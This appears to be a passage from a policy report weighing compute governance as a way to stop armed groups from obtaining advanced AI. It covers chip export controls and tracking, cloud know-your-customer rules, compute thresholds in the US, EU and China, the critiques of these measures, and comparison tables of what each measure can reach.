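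No US law yet requires companies to track exported chips. The defence bill would change that, drawing on the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would choose how exporters must check for diverted chips. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible methods. It expects the department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is small compared with a single $2.5 billion smuggling case, but it excludes what companies would spend.

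A location check can use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a code that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. A chip that should be in Singapore but is in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, can't respond to a server in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds, because the signal has to travel both ways. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer.

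The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

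The bill's wording may matter more than the technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version allows "periodic" inspections, but inspections need to be random or made with very little notice to stop a smuggler from moving the chips first. Inspections are also only one option, and the department would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports both complaints.

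The EU's AI Act doesn't require chip tracking. China has objected to the idea, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its chips or shut them down remotely.

Tracking is much better at finding a smuggled data centre than a small private cluster. Running Kimi K3 takes about 24 data-centre chips, which would fit in a few cabinets. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, or $720,000 to $1.2 million for all 24. A tracking system might reveal that someone had moved the chips, but the authorities would still have to reach them, which is difficult in territory an insurgency controls.

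### Rules for rented computing power

A customer can also use chips without importing them. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A company in a restricted country could therefore rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

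The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule aims to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

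The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the Nvidia chip used earlier to price training runs:

- one chip: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units
- chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Renting 760 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million. At 35% utilisation, they could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The 760-chip threshold is therefore low enough to interfere with a serious attempt at frontier training. But it is about 30 times the number of chips a group would need to run one copy of Kimi K3, and it applies according to where a company has its headquarters, which is a poor way to identify insurgents.

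A know-your-customer rule would be better suited to armed groups because it would make cloud companies verify who was paying. The Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024. The new rule partly serves the same purpose, since it requires data centres to know who owns their large customers. The EU's AI Act regulates those who develop and use AI but doesn't require companies that rent out computers to identify their customers. China's Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 is stricter, at least on paper. It requires internet companies to check customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who won't cooperate.

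Even a strict identity check only confirms who the customer is, so a group can rent chips through a front company or a sympathiser with a clean record. A cloud company could also look for customers who rent far more than their stated business needs, but 24 chips for an hour a day would hardly stand out.

### Reporting duties above a compute threshold

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California has since adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires developers above it to report serious safety incidents. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal process in which the government sees certain models before release. According to RUSI's commentary, a classified threshold determines which ones.

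The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

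China's main generative AI rules, from 2023, depend on how a company offers a model, not on how much compute went into it. Companies whose public-facing services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that would have used a compute threshold, but no such law is in force.

At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run reaches the EU's threshold after about $16 million of computing and California's after about $160 million. No armed group is likely to spend that much, and one that did would be unlikely to notify regulators. The duties tied to these thresholds instead affect the companies whose models a group might use, by requiring better testing and protection against theft. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on millions of another model's answers would use less than a thousandth of the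 computing needed to reach the EU threshold.

### Limits on who may use a model

The US government has no published list of people who may use frontier models, but it can restrict access to a particular model through a letter from the Commerce Secretary, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. Woodward and Rogoyski add that other leading developers have reportedly given the government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

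The EU's powers are more open to public scrutiny than the American threshold, which is classified. RUSI's commentary contrasts that threshold with Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which let the Commission's AI Office demand documents and evaluate a model. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would work for a hosted model, but for an open-weight one it would mostly stop further official downloads.

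China's 2023 rules require a company that finds a user breaking the law with its service to act, for example by limiting or ending the user's access, and to keep records and report the case to the authorities. American companies take similar steps voluntarily when they ban accounts and contact the police.

| Instrument | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip export controls** | In force, with new rules since November 2026 | Common licensing of dual-use exports | Mainly a target, with some controls of its own |
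| **Chip tracking** | In a bill before Congress | No requirement in the AI Act | No general requirement; objects to foreign tracking |
| **Checks on cloud customers** | Licences for large-scale access by companies from embargoed countries; wider rule proposed in 2024 | No duty in the AI Act | General identity checks under counter-terrorism law |
| **Compute thresholds** | No mandatory federal reporting; 10²⁶ FLOP in California | 10²⁵ FLOP, with binding duties | None in force; duties depend on the service |
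| **Limits on users** | Case-by-case orders and company vetting | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Providers must act against illegal use |

### The non-proliferation argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for treating AI chips like the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

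The case for restricting large-scale compute starts with the risk that future AI might let a small group, for example, make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Deterrence works poorly against terrorists, who may have no territory or population to protect, so states have to deny them the means. Even rival governments share an interest in this, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

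Supporters of restricting compute propose a plan with three parts. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, much as they account for enriched uranium. Developers would protect the weights of their best models from theft. Companies would build safeguards into the models they offer to the public. The parts depend on one another because a group that steals a model doesn't need the chips to train it, and a group with an account on a public model needs neither the chips nor stolen weights.

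The comparison between compute and uranium is convincing for building a frontier model but much weaker for using one. A terrorist who gets a bomb's design still needs the uranium, but anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the result of all the compute Moonshot AI used to develop it. Tracking chips therefore protects against misuse only as long as somebody also controls access to the weights.

### Fewer developers and more time

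High costs already limit how many organisations need supervision. Belfield estimates that regulators could focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies, each of which does only one or two frontier training runs a year. Governments could then make access to new chips conditional on accepting oversight. A company that refused risk assessments or had poor security could not buy enough chips for its next model.

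Supervision could help against terrorism if it led to better safeguards, but governments' rules currently give ordinary terrorism little attention.

Restricting compute could also delay the spread of new capabilities by making it more expensive for others to catch up. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, software companies can fix flaws, laboratories can tighten checks on orders, and police can learn what to look for.

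Toner herself draws a different conclusion in her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Costs fall so quickly that a government trying to keep a capability scarce would have to control ever more people and ever cheaper hardware. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the buffer to prepare.

How long the buffer lasts depends on the fastest way for a group to get the capability:

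buffer = the shortest of (time until the group can train it, time until an equal open-weight model appears, time until someone leaks or steals it)

On the earlier estimates of falling costs, a group with $1 million would have to wait roughly three to seven years to train the equivalent of a model that costs $100 million to train. An open-weight model usually catches up in three to seven months, and the group could use that instead of training its own. If chip controls doubled the group's training costs, they would add six months to a year to the longer wait, but the group would already have no reason to wait that long.

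Compute controls can therefore lengthen the buffer mainly by slowing the companies that release open-weight models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American chip controls could indirectly affect what armed groups can obtain. After four years of controls, the leading Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading American ones. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

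Delaying open-weight models by a few months may give a browser company enough time to fix its software, but a provincial hospital with old computers may not install the fixes for years, and no realistic delay would protect it.

The case for restricting compute is stronger when a group wants to run many agents. A thousand agents using an efficient open-weight model would cost about $7 million to $14 million a year. Spent entirely on chips at $2 an hour each, that would pay for about 400 to 800 chips running all year, which is around the threshold in the new American rule. A cloud company could ask a customer of that size what it was doing. Restricting compute wouldn't stop a first attack, but it could prevent a group from making thousands of attempts.

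### Whether danger tracks training compute

Gupta and Reddie reject the assumption behind most of these policies, that a system is dangerous mainly because of how much compute went into it. They call this belief the "LLM Mirage".

Critics of compute thresholds draw their best evidence from the battlefield. Ukraine's military uses models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Critics also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin built to train software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. No compute threshold would catch either system. A rule based on compute can also burden a huge model that nobody could use as a weapon.

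Gupta and Reddie also argue that vague aims make the rules unstable. Officials never defined the "weaponisation" they wanted to prevent, so they had no standard for judging policy changes. The debate could then shift from security to sales, as it did when the Trump administration approved H200 exports. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by what an AI system can do and what people intend to do with it, and measure it with regularly updated tests that cover data and algorithms as well as compute.

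Critics are right that compute controls are almost useless against drones. But the small model a drone uses to recognise vehicles can't write malicious software or explain why a bomb failed. For general-purpose systems, more compute still tends to mean more ability. Gupta and Reddie's proposed tests would measure danger more directly, but a regulator could run them only after someone had trained the model. Regulators could sensibly use compute to decide which models to test, then use the results to decide what to do next.

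Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger older ones, and developers can improve a finished model with better data, tools or longer reasoning, improvements that a count of training FLOP may miss. AISI's later tests of hacking agents with larger token budgets support this last point.

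Efficiency gains make a fixed threshold less useful every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 2.7-fold a year, the central estimate used earlier, then:

time for the requirement to fall tenfold = ln 10 ÷ ln 2.7 ≈ 2.3 years

A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need only 10²⁵ a little over two years later, and would fall below the EU's threshold soon after. Raising the threshold to spare smaller companies would exclude more such models, while lowering it would include many harmless ones. Hooker suggests updating thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other signs of risk.

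The EU's law partly addresses her objection, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Supporters also defend a threshold as a first filter, and Belfield expects it to rise over time so that it covers only frontier models. But an armed group may be satisfied with a model that was at the frontier two years ago, and a rising threshold would no longer cover models of that ability.

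### Efficient, hidden and scattered training

Kembery argues that five developments in AI threaten compute governance by undermining the assumptions it rests on: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open weights ("SHADOW"). These developments reinforce one another. For example, a small model takes less compute to train, so it is easier to hide, and anyone can build on it if its weights are open.

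Kembery describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which the biggest models help researchers find better algorithms, which then reduce the compute everyone else needs. This was speculation in 2024 and is more plausible now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Kembery also warns that unknown limits could stop small models from improving, and doesn't claim that compute governance has failed. Kembery proposes adding controls on algorithms, data and scattered hardware.

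Decentralised training could remove the need for one large, visible site. In an ordinary training run, however, the chips exchange updates to the model after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. For a model with 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, every exchange involves about 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. If a training step takes ten seconds, the chips spend over 99% of their time waiting.

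Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares the combined change. If the sites exchange results every 500 steps, they work for 83 minutes and then wait for 27, so the chips are busy about 76% of the time. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, this way on machines across three continents. The model was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about one eight-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

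Decentralised training spreads chips across many sites, which makes them harder to find but doesn't reduce the number needed. A frontier run would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and each extra site adds people who might reveal the project. Decentralised training is therefore a bigger problem for regulators who want to monitor companies and states than for anyone worried about an insurgency training its own frontier model. It could help a group train a much smaller model, but one rented machine may be enough for that.

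### Smuggling

Export controls have not stopped large-scale chip smuggling. The chips in the March 2026 case were worth $2.5 billion, at least half the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. If dealers moved that many chips to China, as alleged, a cartel could probably obtain a few dozen.

Chip controls can still be useful even if some chips are smuggled. They raise the price, make suppliers unwilling to provide repairs and force the buyer to deal with people who might be informants. These obstacles are greater for a group that wants thousands of chips for months than for one that wants 24. Tracking chips would make the larger purchase even riskier. Smuggling therefore weakens the controls most against small private systems, which they could do little to prevent anyway.

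Smuggling is a more serious objection to controls on China, where buyers have far more money and the state may tolerate the trade. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. Chinese developers may therefore keep releasing better open-weight models, which armed groups can use, even if the United States stops all smuggling.

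### Open-weight releases

Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, supporters of restriction must focus on future releases. The EU can require tests and protections for risky open-weight models on its market, and the United States could impose conditions on its own developers, but neither can easily prevent a release in China.

A ban on the most capable open-weight releases would lengthen the buffer more directly than any chip rule. It would also hurt hospitals and small companies that use such models to keep data private, and researchers who need the weights to study how models work. RUSI's commentary describes national and regional projects in Latin America, Southeast Asia and Africa that aim to reduce dependence on foreign companies. Singapore has built its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen.

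Restricting hosted models could make this problem worse. According to the commentary, countries that fear losing access to American models will rely more on open-weight ones, which would give developers more reason to release them. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a similar lesson from satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, and American control over the technology weakened.

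### Costs to poorer states and researchers

Gupta and Reddie argue that compute controls ration access by wealth and alliances instead of by evidence of danger. A giant company can afford lawyers, secure buildings and outside testers, while a university or small laboratory often can't. Import caps such as those in the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have kept poorer countries dependent on foreign AI services. In their view, people in those countries face more immediate harm from imported surveillance systems, which need far less compute than a frontier model and attract less attention.

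Belfield replies that a high threshold exempts small developers, and that for larger ones the cost of complying is small compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a good answer on reporting duties, but it doesn't help a company in Brazil or Indonesia that now has to wait for an American licence before it can import chips. Belfield also proposes an international agency that would share AI's benefits with countries that accept its safety rules, but no such agency exists.

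Restricting large-scale compute could hurt governments fighting insurgencies. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a state can lose access to advanced AI for defence while its enemies still have it. Nigeria or Somalia might struggle to import chips for intelligence work or to keep access to the best hosted models, while ISWAP or al-Shabaab used a model they had downloaded for free. Neither country's army needs a frontier data centre, so cheap and dependable access to hosted models would solve most of the problem, provided the US government didn't withdraw it.

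### What each instrument can reach

The following ratings are rough judgements that assume governments enforce the rules reasonably well. They cover only a group's own access to AI and leave out the indirect effect of chip controls on Chinese developers. Chip controls most restrict frontier training and large private deployments, and do almost nothing to stop a group from using a chatbot account or a small downloaded model.

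| What the group does | Chip export controls | Chip tracking | Checks on cloud customers | Duties above a compute threshold | Limits on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot account | None | None | None | Slight, through better safeguards | Moderate, but a front person can sign up |
| Buys resold access | None | None | None | Slight | Slight |
| Runs a small download on a laptop or gaming card | None or slight | None | None | None after release | None |
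| Runs a very large download on 24 chips | Slight | Slight | Moderate if it rents | None after release | None |
| Steals weights and runs them | Slight | Slight | Moderate if it rents | Moderate, through security duties | None after the theft |
| Trains a small drone-guidance model | None | None | None | None | None |
| Runs a thousand agents on a hosted model | None | None | None | Slight | Strong, because the company can see the traffic |
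| Runs a thousand agents on its own or rented chips | Moderate | Moderate | Strong if it rents | None | None |
| Trains a frontier model | Strong | Strong | Strong if it rents | Moderate, by exposing unreported runs | None |
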